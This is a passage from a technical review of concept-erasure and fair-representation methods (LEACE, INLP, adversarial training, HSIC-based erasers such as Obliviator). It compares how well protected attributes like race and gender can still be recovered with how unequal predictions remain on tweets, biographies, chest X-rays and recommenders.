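The same problem may affect other tests of linear removal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also subtracted regression predictions that depended on each patient's attributes. A neural network could still predict sex from the result with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. They attribute this to nonlinear information that the linear method didn't remove, but the subtraction itself could have added some of that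 information.

### Leaked treatment and missed diagnoses

When a hospital shares embeddings that reveal a patient's treatment, the disclosure is harmful whether or not any classifier uses the tube. If the hospital keeps the embeddings and releases only diagnoses, the tube matters only if it changes those diagnoses.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases treated with a chest tube and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had tubes, the overall score hid the network's weakness on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found signs of the same reliance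 on chest tubes in a medical image model. Among images without a pneumothorax, those with a tube received higher confidence scores for the disease.

Erasing tube information across the whole population doesn't correct this. In the Dunedin data, a linear classifier on the original embeddings distinguished treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.886 for untreated ones. After LEACE, the figures were 0.614 and 0.808, so the gap reversed and roughly tripled, and the classifier also became worse at detecting untreated cases. After TC-LEACE, they were 0.887 and 0.854, so the gap was about half its original size, but detection of untreated cases was still slightly worse than with the original embeddings.

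He, Li and colleagues derived a formula that predicts much of this damage. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, and a pneumothorax raises the average score by Δ standard deviations with or without a tube. Under linear guardedness, the AUROC for treated pneumothoraces against images with neither condition is

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).

Without the forced shift, it would be Φ(Δ/√2). If that value is 0.886, as it was for untreated cases, and β is 0.77, the formula gives 0.61, close to the measured 0.614. A fuller version of the formula, which allows Δ to differ between the groups, predicted a loss of 0.146 on pairs that differ in tube status, compared with a measured loss of 0.128. On CelebA, its average error was about 0.003. A hospital can therefore estimate the loss for a linear classifier before erasing anything.

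Race and sex may behave differently from a tube, which is a visible object closely tied to one disease. Kim and colleagues used 230,697 X-rays to measure how much linear classifiers for ten chest conditions depended on various attributes. A linear probe could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting its linear component lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, yet subtracting it lowered their AUROC by 0.018. The largest difference in AUROC between racial groups averaged 0.071, and subtracting race only reduced it to 0.070. The classifiers therefore performed unequally across racial groups for reasons that linear removal didn't address.

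A hospital worried about unequal diagnoses rather than disclosure can measure and adjust the error rates directly. Petersen and colleagues point out that equal error rates don't require the representations to match within each diagnosis.

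## Eight classifiers compared on hidden information and unequal predictions

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing a protected attribute from a representation makes predictions more equal, as engineers often expect. They trained classifiers in eight ways and measured how well an attacker could read the attribute from each representation and how unequal the predictions were. Several classifiers' predictions became much more equal while the attribute stayed about as readable as before. There is less evidence on whether predictions stay unequal once the attribute is gone, because only one classifier came close to hiding it.

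### The eight methods

The first task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. The protected attribute was race, again estimated from dialect. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of those in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. The test tweets had no such correlation. The second task was to predict which of 28 professions a person had from their biography, with gender as the protected attribute. Each classifier used two trainable layers to turn the output of a frozen pretrained network into a representation, and a classification layer to make a prediction from that representation.

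The untreated classifier learned only the task. INLP trained linear probes, each on examples with the same task label, and projected out the directions they found. The adversarial method trained the encoder against three adversaries at once.

Two methods target the predictions rather than the representation. FairBatch changes how often training draws examples from each group, depending on how unequal the predictions currently are. EO-GLB adds a penalty when the loss differs between groups with the same task label. A third method, Gate, gives the network the protected attribute as an extra input and trains it on balanced data.

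The last two methods were Shen and colleagues' own. They use contrastive learning, which arranges representations by pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart. Training minimizes

L_task + α·L_label − β·L_attribute.

L_label is small when examples with the same task label are close together, and L_attribute is small when examples from the same group are close together. Subtracting L_attribute therefore rewards the encoder for mixing the groups. One version mixes them across the whole dataset, and the other within each task label.

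To score the predictions, Shen and colleagues took the true positive rate gap for each label, computed the root mean square of the gaps and subtracted it from 100. For example, gaps of 10 and 20 points give a score of 84.2. Leakage is the accuracy of a neural network trained to predict the attribute from the representation. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
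|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Three adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gate | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, whole dataset | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
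| Contrastive, within labels | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On the tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 38.8 points to 14.4, but leakage fell by only 1.2 points. FairBatch had the highest fairness score and slightly more leakage than the untreated classifier. Gate's representation included race as an input and so revealed it every time, yet its fairness score was 90.1. The whole-dataset contrastive method reduced leakage almost to the 50% expected by chance but scored 88.1, slightly below four methods with far more leakage.

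On the biographies, the same contrastive method had both the least leakage and the lowest fairness score. The score was 0.8 points below the untreated classifier's, about as much as scores varied between runs. Shen and colleagues suspected that contrastive learning works less well with many classes, so they repeated the test with two, four, six and eight professions. The contrastive methods had one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness with two professions and the worst with eight.

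None of the biography classifiers came close to hiding gender. In the training data, 54% of the biographies describe men, and guessing the more common gender in each profession would be right 63% of the time. Leakage of 76.3% is well above both figures, so the biography results don't show what happens to predictions when a representation contains no more information about gender than the profession does.

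### Two correlations from eight methods

Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between low leakage and the fairness score, which was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. They concluded that leakage and fairness are essentially unrelated. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites this result as evidence that how well an attribute can be decoded from a model is independent of how fairly the model performs.

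The correlations can't support such a general conclusion. To compute them, Shen and colleagues sorted the eight methods into five groups, such as the two contrastive methods. They fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to each method's five runs, drew 20,000 simulated points from each group and correlated all 100,000 points. This gives the groups equal weight, but the simulated points contain no information beyond the original 40 runs. Runs of the same method also give similar results, so there are effectively only about eight independent observations. If the eight methods were a random sample, a correlation of 0.072 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.74.

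The result also depends on which methods are included. A correlation calculated directly from the eight tweet averages is 0.10. Removing Gate, which reveals race by design, raises it to 0.25, while removing only the untreated classifier lowers it to −0.22.

Another limitation is that Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings by how close its accuracy and fairness came to 100%, without considering leakage. This narrowed the range of fairness scores. Their appendix lists 300 INLP probes for a representation of 300 numbers. Projecting out 300 perpendicular directions would delete the whole representation, so the INLP classifier in the table probably comes from an earlier round. More rounds might have reduced leakage further while lowering accuracy.

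The individual comparisons are more convincing than the correlations. Gate and FairBatch are enough to show that a classifier can make fair predictions even when its representation contains information about race.

### Why fairer predictions can come from leaky representations

An attacker can use everything in a representation, but a linear head with two classes uses only one weighted sum. Suppose h = (m, g), where m measures sentiment and g is +1 for one dialect and −1 for the other. A head that computes m + 0.5g gives one group a one-point advantage. If training reduces the weight on g to zero, the advantage disappears, but an attacker can still read the dialect from g every time. Methods such as FairBatch can make predictions more equal this way. INLP deletes directions that a linear head could use but leaves nonlinear patterns, which a neural attacker can read but a linear head can't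 easily use.

A classifier can even use the attribute to treat groups equally. Suppose happy tweets score 2 on average in one dialect and 1 in the other, because the pretrained network works less well on the second dialect. With a single cutoff of 1.5, the classifier would miss many more happy tweets in the second dialect. If it has information about the dialect, it can add a point to every score in the second one. Gate may do something similar, though Shen and colleagues didn't examine how it uses race.

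A theorem in *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) helps explain why leakage was such a poor guide here. If the best possible attacker is right a share a of the time, averaged equally over two groups, then the acceptance rates of any decision based on h can differ by at most

2a − 1.

The limit on the gap is 8 points for leakage of 54.2%, 58 points for 78.8%, and 73 points for 86.7%. The treated tweet classifiers had gaps of about 9 to 16 points, so the limit was far above the actual gap for all but one of them. A gap of 10 points can stay the same when the limit falls from 100 points to 58. Leakage is informative about the gap only when it is close to chance, where a difference of a few points matters a great deal.

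The theorem also concerns acceptance rates, and equal acceptance rates don't guarantee equal true positive rates. They would also cause errors in the biography data, where 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men in the training set are nurses. If the representation were fully independent of gender, any head would label the same share of women and men as nurses, so it would have to miss many of the women who are nurses or mislabel men who aren't.

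In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove that independence within each task label equalizes both true positive and false positive rates. They propose training a separate adversary for each task label. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) has a similar aim but uses one adversary that also takes the label as input.

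The within-label contrastive method was supposed to achieve the same thing, but it did worse on the tweets than the whole-dataset version. The method didn't produce the independence that the theorem requires, so this result isn't a fair test of the theory. Race and sentiment are unrelated in the test tweets, so a representation that was independent of race within each sentiment would also be independent of race overall. An attacker would then have scored 50%, but the actual attacker scored 80.1%.

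### Leakage at the hidden layer and at the output

If a head uses only part of the information that can be read from the hidden layer, leakage from its outputs should follow unequal predictions more closely than leakage from the hidden layer does. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, used a linear attacker to measure both kinds of leakage on the same models. They used the same kind of tweets, with the same correlation in the training data and a balanced test set. The true negative rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of sad tweets that the classifier identifies.

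| Classifier | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | True negative rate gap | Hidden-layer leakage | Output leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.59 | 31.81 | 48.41 | 85.56 | 70.09 |
| INLP | 68.54 | 25.13 | 40.70 | 66.64 | 66.19 |
| One adversary | 74.25 | 13.01 | 28.55 | 84.33 | 61.48 |
| Three adversaries | 74.08 | 12.04 | 31.76 | 85.31 | 63.23 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.52 | 8.42 | 24.74 | 84.52 | 61.09 |

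INLP reduced hidden-layer leakage by 19 points but output leakage by only 4. The adversarial classifiers did almost the reverse, reducing output leakage more than hidden-layer leakage. An engineer who checked only the hidden layer with a linear probe would have chosen INLP, even though its gaps between groups were much larger than those of any adversarial classifier.

Han and colleagues' own method, diverse adversaries, penalizes each pair of adversaries for producing similar internal features. The gaps were smaller and varied less between runs with this penalty. Three adversaries without it did about as well as one.

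On these test data, output leakage is nearly the same measurement as the two gaps. Half of each group's tweets are happy, so the share of tweets that the classifier labels happy differs between the groups by the average of the two gaps, provided the errors follow the correlation in the training data. Someone who guesses race from the predicted sentiment is therefore right

50% + (true positive rate gap + true negative rate gap)/4

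of the time. For the untreated classifier this gives 70.06%, and the attacker scored 70.09%. The attacker did one to three points better than the formula on the adversarial classifiers, probably because it saw the score as well as the decision. With unequal base rates, the true labels would also contribute to output leakage, and the match would break down.

The contrastive classifier with 54.2% leakage has a fairness score of 88.1, which means a root mean square gap of 11.9 points, even though its leakage looks close to chance. If those gaps follow the training correlation, the same formula implies that an attacker could guess race correctly from the classifier's decisions alone between 54.2% and 56.0% of the time. The neural attacker had the whole representation and did no better than the bottom of that range, so it probably missed some information about race.

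Han and colleagues attribute some of the remaining hidden leakage to the frozen pretrained network. They argue that adversarial training would have to adjust that network to produce an unbiased representation. But Shen and colleagues froze the same network, and their contrastive method still reduced leakage to 54.2%. The trainable layers can evidently remove most of the information about race, but adversarial training didn't achieve this.

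INLP also did much worse here than in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where its gap was 14.4 points. The probes' training data may explain part of this. Probes trained on all the tweets can remove sentiment along with race, as Kumar and colleagues warned, and the drop in accuracy to 68.54% fits this. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by training each probe on tweets of a single sentiment.

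### Recommender systems

Comparing different methods can hide a relation that exists within each one. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) looked for relations both across methods and within each one. They trained film recommenders on MovieLens, a dataset of about 6,000 users, and on synthetic data in which they could vary how much the groups' tastes differed. One attacker guessed each user's gender or age group from the model's representation of the user, and others guessed from the top 40 recommendations.

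Reducing the information in the representation made recommendations more similar across groups. On MovieLens, the AUROC of attackers on the recommendations fell to about 0.5 while the attacker on the representations still scored around 0.6. Removing further information would risk making recommendations worse without making them measurably more equal.

The representation score was much less useful for choosing between methods. One method edited a user's viewing history until a classifier could no longer identify the group, and another trained a filter against an adversary. Models with the same score could give quite different recommendations. The method that benefited more from a given reduction in the score on MovieLens benefited less than the other on synthetic data with smaller differences in taste. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the score is at best an upper limit on how much demographics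 can influence the recommendations.

Some of the difference between the two scores comes from weak attackers. A list of 40 films is hard to learn from, and the neural attacker sometimes did worse than a simple rule based on how popular each film was with the smaller group. The recommendations may have contained more information than the attackers detected. Weak attackers can't easily explain the reversal between datasets, though.

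Researchers in medical imaging also disagree about how much encoding matters. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease classifiers encode age, race and sex, and it attributes fairness gaps to this encoding. Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray results suggest that encoding matters less, since linearly removing race barely changed the differences in performance between racial groups.

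### The case for removing the attribute anyway

These experiments test one fixed head on one task. Someone who shares a representation can't know which heads other people will train on it, and those heads may use information that the tested head doesn't.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies. They then correlated the gender gap in true positive rate for each profession with that profession's share of women. The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.32 after training on a subset with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, but gender was almost as easy to extract from the second model as from the first. When they froze the second model's encoder and retrained only the classification layer on the original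 data, the correlation rose to 0.70.

Across Orgad and colleagues' profession models, the ease of extracting gender with a probe explained 5% of the variation in total true positive rate gaps before the retraining and 45% afterward. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, it explained 82% even before retraining. The relation that Shen and colleagues didn't find can therefore be strong when models differ mainly in their training data. Orgad and colleagues recommend measuring extractability before reusing a debiased model, which is sensible even for an engineer who cares only about predictions.

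McNamara and colleagues describe an arrangement for untrusted data users, in which a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank trains on the cleaned version, and a regulator checks the bureau's guarantee. The limit of 2a − 1 applies to every decision the bank could make from that data, including ones not yet planned. Fixing a single head, as FairBatch does, does not limit other decisions in this way.

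*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user set a limit on the difference in acceptance rates and choose the confidence required. The method learns a representation from one part of the data, trains an adversary on that representation, and uses a separate part of the data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the difference the adversary can produce. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no representation. In tests on three datasets, six competing methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. The guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which is difficult to find. In practice the method trains an approximate one, so a stronger adversary could exceed the limit.

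A bureau protecting against unknown uses is also limited to protecting acceptance rates. To equalize true positive rates, it would have to match the groups within each task label, which it can't do for unknown tasks. Zhao and Gordon prove that matching the groups' representations leads to similar overall error rates if the best decision rules for the two groups are nearly the same, but a bureau would have trouble checking this condition for a task it has never seen.

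Removal can also help when a correlation in the training data won't exist where the classifier is used. Every treatment raised accuracy on Shen and colleagues' tweets, where the test data lacked the training correlation, but only Gate clearly did so on the biographies, where the correlation remained. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that if training and test data follow the same distribution, removal can't both delete information that ordinary training would have encoded and preserve everything useful for the task. The proof assumes that ordinary training encodes only useful information, and Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with verb tense contradicts that assumption. But in Jones and colleagues' tests on medical images, adversarial removal never clearly improved accuracy when the two distributions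 matched, which is consistent with the proof's conclusion.

They then introduced biases into the training data and tested on unbiased images. Removing the attribute helped the disadvantaged group when they corrupted that group's images and the attribute was easy to read. It helped little when they dropped some of the group's examples or changed its labels. When the attribute was hard to read, removing it made the classifier less accurate for both groups, probably because the classifier needed the same features that revealed the attribute to detect disease.

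## Biographies erased against nonlinear attackers

None of the biography classifiers that Shen and colleagues compared came close to hiding gender, so their experiment didn't show what happens to profession predictions once gender is nearly removed. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested an eraser that targets all dependencies between a representation and gender, including nonlinear ones. They erased until attackers predicted gender about as well as always guessing "man" would. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell by more than half but didn't reach zero, and profession accuracy also fell.

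Men make up 53.7% of the biographies, and always guessing "professor" would be right about 30% of the time.

### From covariance to the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion

Obliviator needs a number that is zero only when the representation h and the attribute A are independent. Covariance is the natural place to start. The cross-covariance matrix

C = E[(h − E[h])(A − E[A])ᵀ]

lists how each number in h covaries with membership of each group. The sum of its squared entries is zero exactly when every group has the same mean representation, which is linear guardedness. In the −2/+2 data, where men are at −2 and +2 and women at −1 and +1, this sum is zero.

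One can still detect gender there by computing the covariance after applying nonlinear functions to h. Call the list of results φ(h), the features of h. If the list includes h², which is 4 for every man and 1 for every woman, the covariance is no longer zero. Nobody knows in advance which features will matter, so kernel methods use an enormous list without ever writing it out. A kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) measures the similarity of two representations, and for many useful lists it has a short formula. The Gaussian kernel,

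k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²),

is close to 1 for neighbors and close to 0 for distant points, and it corresponds to infinitely many features. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, is the sum of the squared covariances between all the features of h and all the features of A. With a Gaussian kernel on h, it is zero exactly when h and A are independent.

To estimate HSIC from n people, let K be the table of similarities between their representations. Let L be a table with 1 for each pair in the same group and 0 for every other pair. The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts averages, and the estimate is

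trace(KHLH)/n².

For two groups of equal size, this estimate is the total similarity within groups minus the total similarity between groups, divided by 2n². With one person at each of the four points in the −2/+2 data, both totals are 0 if similarity is the plain product xx′, so the estimate is 0. If similarity is (xx′)², the totals are 68 within groups and 32 between groups, and the estimate is 36/32 = 1.125.

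HSIC also depends on scale. If every representation is multiplied by a tiny constant, a Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same value for every pair, so HSIC falls almost to zero even though no information has been lost. Akbari and colleagues therefore rescale each person's representation before computing HSIC.

### Why earlier kernel erasers fell short

In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) delete the directions of h that covary most with the attribute. On GloVe word vectors, deleting two directions cut a linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear attackers could still predict gender after 30 deletions. Their kernel version, kSAL, deletes directions from the features φ(h) instead. After two deletions, attackers that used the same kernel as kSAL predicted gender correctly about half the time or less.

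Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, adapted the linear eraser RLACE to kernel features and found that an attacker with a different kernel could still recover the erased attribute.

The −2/+2 data show why. If the features are h and h², only h² covaries with gender, so the eraser deletes it and keeps h. An attacker then recovers h² by squaring h. Deleting directions from the features stops attackers who use them linearly, but not attackers who apply another nonlinear function to what remains.

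A Gaussian kernel doesn't solve this on its own. Every Gaussian feature vector has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, and deleting a component makes the vector shorter. No actual representation has the erased features, so the theorem about independence doesn't apply to them. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues train a network to find an actual representation whose features match the erased ones, but only approximately.

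Shao and colleagues also tried kSAL on 15,000 biographies. With a polynomial kernel, the true positive rate gap fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and profession accuracy stayed at 77%. With a Gaussian kernel, the gap rose from 0.23 to 0.31 and accuracy from 61% to 68%. They saw heavy overfitting with the Gaussian kernel, so this result is probably weak evidence about erasure itself.

### Obliviator's two steps

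Obliviator measures HSIC on the output of an encoder, which is what an attacker would actually receive. It works in rounds of two steps.

In the first step, it trains a small neural network to turn its input x into an output z that minimizes

HSIC(z, A) − τ₁·HSIC(z, h) − τ₂·HSIC(z, x) − τ₃·HSIC(z, Y).

The first term penalizes dependence on gender. The others reward dependence on the original representation h, this round's input x and the profession Y. Engineers without profession labels can drop the last term. Akbari and colleagues call this the unsupervised version. They keep the h and x terms even when they have the labels, because HSIC adds up many patterns into one number and training tends to lose the weak ones. A pattern only weakly related to the profession labels may be clearer in h.

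The second step solves an eigenvalue problem, with no training, to find functions of z that covary strongly with h, x and Y but have zero covariance with gender. The values of the strongest functions become the next round's input. Zero covariance alone would give only the limited protection of kSAL, because an attacker could recover gender by combining these functions nonlinearly. The next encoder therefore has to remove the remaining gender information.

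The rounds are necessary. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without them, attackers' accuracy on gender fell at first and then leveled off above chance, even with four hidden layers. The last few points of accuracy also take the longest to remove. On BERT's representations, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower attackers' accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 483 seconds to lower it to chance, and accuracy was below 60% for about two-thirds of that time.

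The output can become very small. At one stage of erasing a BERT model fine-tuned on professions, the original 768 numbers had been reduced to the values of three functions. From these, attackers identified gender about 60% of the time, and a classifier still identified the profession about 85% of the time. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that this shrinking prevents engineers from putting the erased vector back into the language model it came from.

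### Profession accuracy at each level of gender recovery

The best of the five earlier erasers that Akbari and colleagues tested still let attackers predict gender 14 percentage points above chance from fine-tuned BERT representations of the biographies, and 8 points above chance without fine-tuning. Obliviator brought their accuracy down to chance in both cases, and profession accuracy was higher than with the earlier erasers at every level of gender recovery.

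In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham reran Obliviator to compare it with their own eraser. The table gives profession accuracy at roughly equal levels of gender recovery. Obliviator's range covers the versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender recovered | Profession, before erasure | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, Simai and colleagues |
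|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | – | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA 1B | 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

Akbari and colleagues had found that erasure reduces profession accuracy less with more capable language models. GPT-2 did about as well as BERT, LLaMA did better, and DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy when the eraser had profession labels. The rerun doesn't support the DeepSeek result, since even 70% is almost 15 points below the original accuracy. The group that ran the comparison also developed the winning method, but its choice of runs shouldn't have put Obliviator at a disadvantage, because it reported the best of five for every method.

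### Ten attackers

For each erased representation, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks from different random starts and seven support vector machines with different settings, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten.

One of their side experiments shows why the variety of attackers matters. After they erased gender with the single four-layer encoder, neural networks predicted it no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When they then used Obliviator's second step to reduce the number of dimensions, new neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The erased representation still contained gender information in a form the first networks had trouble learning, so an engineer who tested only neural networks would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

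By the end of the erasure, a network with five hidden layers could barely memorize the genders of the people it trained on. This suggests that men's and women's representations overlap, because a network that flexible should still have fitted its own training data if gender were present but hard to find.

This measurement is strong evidence, but it does not guarantee erasure. The theorem requires HSIC to be zero for the whole population. Obliviator minimizes an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, approximates the kernel with random features to save memory, and may not find the best encoder. Akbari and colleagues say a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

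### Reconstruction with independence

Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to remove the attribute, but they preserve the rest differently. Their encoder turns h into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z and the person's true attribute. Training minimizes

‖h − decoder(z, A)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, A).

Since the decoder receives gender separately, z doesn't need to contain it. The method uses no profession labels.

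The argument for reconstruction takes one line. If z is computed from h alone and is independent of A, then

I(h; z) = H(h | A) − H(h | z, A),

where H(h | A) is the uncertainty about h that remains once A is known. The data fix the first term. If the decoder rebuilds h perfectly, the second is zero, and z keeps as much information about h as any representation independent of A can. HSIC is a poor substitute here because of its dependence on scale. Two codes with the same HSIC can contain different amounts of information.

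The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. Simai and colleagues assume that h is a reversible combination of A and other content independent of A, and they state the result for discrete variables. They also require perfect reconstruction and exact independence in the whole population. The protection against attackers comes from the independence assumption alone, and the theorem adds that no other information is lost.

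A simulation tested what happens when the other content isn't independent of the attribute, by increasingly tying one of three hidden numbers to it. Attackers did no better than chance at recovering the attribute, however strong the tie. The encoder kept the two unrelated numbers almost perfectly but gradually lost the third as the tie strengthened.

On the BERT biographies, three other types of attacker identified gender correctly 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, within about three points of the accuracy from always guessing "man". Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly, though only on tweets with race as the attribute. They computed HSIC on new tweets and compared it with the values after shuffling the race labels. With 1,000 tweets, none of 20 tests detected any dependence. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 did in the mention-prediction data and 10 of 20 in the sentiment data, when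 chance alone would produce about one. Some information about race therefore remained, and a user with enough data could detect it.

In another recent method, Avitan and colleagues train a neural attacker and shift every representation to defeat it. To limit the damage, they move each representation only along directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. Across 119 settings with text and images, the best version of their method leaked less than Obliviator for the same limit on damage to other concepts. They didn't compare it with the method of Simai and colleagues.

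### What independence costs

When profession and gender are associated, no eraser can hide gender completely and keep everything about profession. The earlier example has 40 male surgeons, 10 female surgeons, 10 male nurses and 40 female nurses. If the representation is independent of gender, any head labels the same share of men and women as surgeons. If that share is 80%, the head can label every man correctly, but it labels 40 women as surgeons when only 10 are. At least 30 women then get the wrong label, so overall accuracy is at most 70%, and no other share allows higher accuracy.

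The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on how much accuracy a profession classifier must lose on the biographies to make its predictions independent of gender. In Shen and colleagues' data, guessing the more common gender in each profession is right 63% of the time. This implies that between about 17% and 35% of the women would have to change profession to match the men's distribution. A perfect classifier would therefore have to lose between about 8 and 16 percentage points of accuracy. An imperfect one could lose less, because some of its existing errors may already bring its predictions for women and men closer together.

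Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss from erasure reflects what a particular language model has learned and not necessarily a real link between profession and gender. They are partly right. On BERT, Obliviator with profession labels lost about 20 points in the rerun, while the reconstruction method lost about 6 at the same level of gender recovery, so roughly two-thirds of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. But a better language model can't raise the ceiling, because it comes from the data.

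Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, study how much information of any kind can survive. They assume a finite set of possible representations, with no representation shared between groups. If z is independent of A, then

I(h; z) ≤ H(h | A).

An eraser can reach this limit when the groups' distributions are the same apart from the order of their entries. It then pairs each representation in one group with an equally common one in the other and gives both the same code. If the distributions differ, the eraser must assign some codes at random and loses more information. Finding the assignment with the least randomness is intractable in general, but a fast approximation comes within about half a bit of that minimum.

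The limit counts all information equally, whether or not it helps with the task. In the surgeon example, let each of the four combinations of gender and profession be one representation. H(h | A) is 0.72 bits, and an eraser can keep all of it by using the earlier pairing, which gives male surgeons and female nurses one code and the other two groups another. But those codes carry no information about profession. Another eraser could give all the surgeons one code and the male nurses a second, then randomly assign 30 of the 40 female nurses to the first code and the other 10 to the second. It keeps only 0.40 bits, but a head can reach the full 70% accuracy. Engineers who know the task can therefore get higher accuracy by designing the eraser for it, at least in principle.

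On real embeddings, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues must estimate the groups' distributions, so the guarantee is no longer exact. Their method still leaked much less than earlier erasers when they removed gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. A toxicity classifier trained on the erased comment embeddings depended less on religion and was only slightly less accurate.

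Akbari and colleagues measured the loss on tweets by varying how strongly race and sentiment were associated. They used Obliviator without sentiment labels and stopped it when attackers identified race 75%, 65% or 55% of the time. Each row of the table is a dataset in which the given share of happy tweets is in African-American English and the same share of sad tweets is in Standard American English. The last column gives the true positive rate gap in percentage points, before erasure and at the 55% level.

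| Share | Sentiment accuracy, untreated | Race at 75% | Race at 65% | Race at 55% | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 13.6, 9.1 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 24.1, 10.5 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 32.1, 9.2 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% | 38.2, 9.2 |

Hiding race lowered accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment were not associated, but by almost 15 points when the association was strongest, because a tweet's sentiment was then good evidence of its author's race. In the dataset with the strongest association, the gap had already fallen to 9.2 points when attackers still identified race 65% of the time. Erasing further lowered accuracy by another 6 points and did not change the gap.

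### The remaining gap

Akbari and colleagues also measured how unequal the predictions from the untuned language models' representations were. The difference in prediction rates is the average difference between groups in how often the classifier predicts each label. All figures are in percentage points.

| Data | True positive rate gap, before | After Obliviator | Difference in prediction rates, before | After Obliviator |
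|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 15.7 | 4.6 | 2.04 | 1.47 |
| Biographies, DeepSeek | 15.2 | 6.6 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| Tweets, mention prediction | 21.1 | 4.2 | 21.9 | 0.6 |

For the tweets, the classifier predicted each label almost equally often for both groups, as independence requires. The biography figures don't fit independence. How often the classifier predicted a profession differed between men and women by an average of 1.47 points. If that average weights all 28 professions equally, the differences add up to 41 points, and someone who saw only the predicted profession could guess gender correctly about 60% of the time, with men and women weighted equally. The same calculation gives 64% before the erasure. Either these figures come from a stage at which attackers could still recover some gender information, or the ten attackers missed something that the profession classifier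 used.

The true positive rate gap could remain even if attackers could learn nothing about gender from the representation alone, because a representation independent of gender overall can still depend on it within a profession. In the surgeon example, the head with 70% accuracy could correctly classify every male nurse but only 10 of the 40 female nurses.

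## Language models screening job applicants with race and gender directions removed

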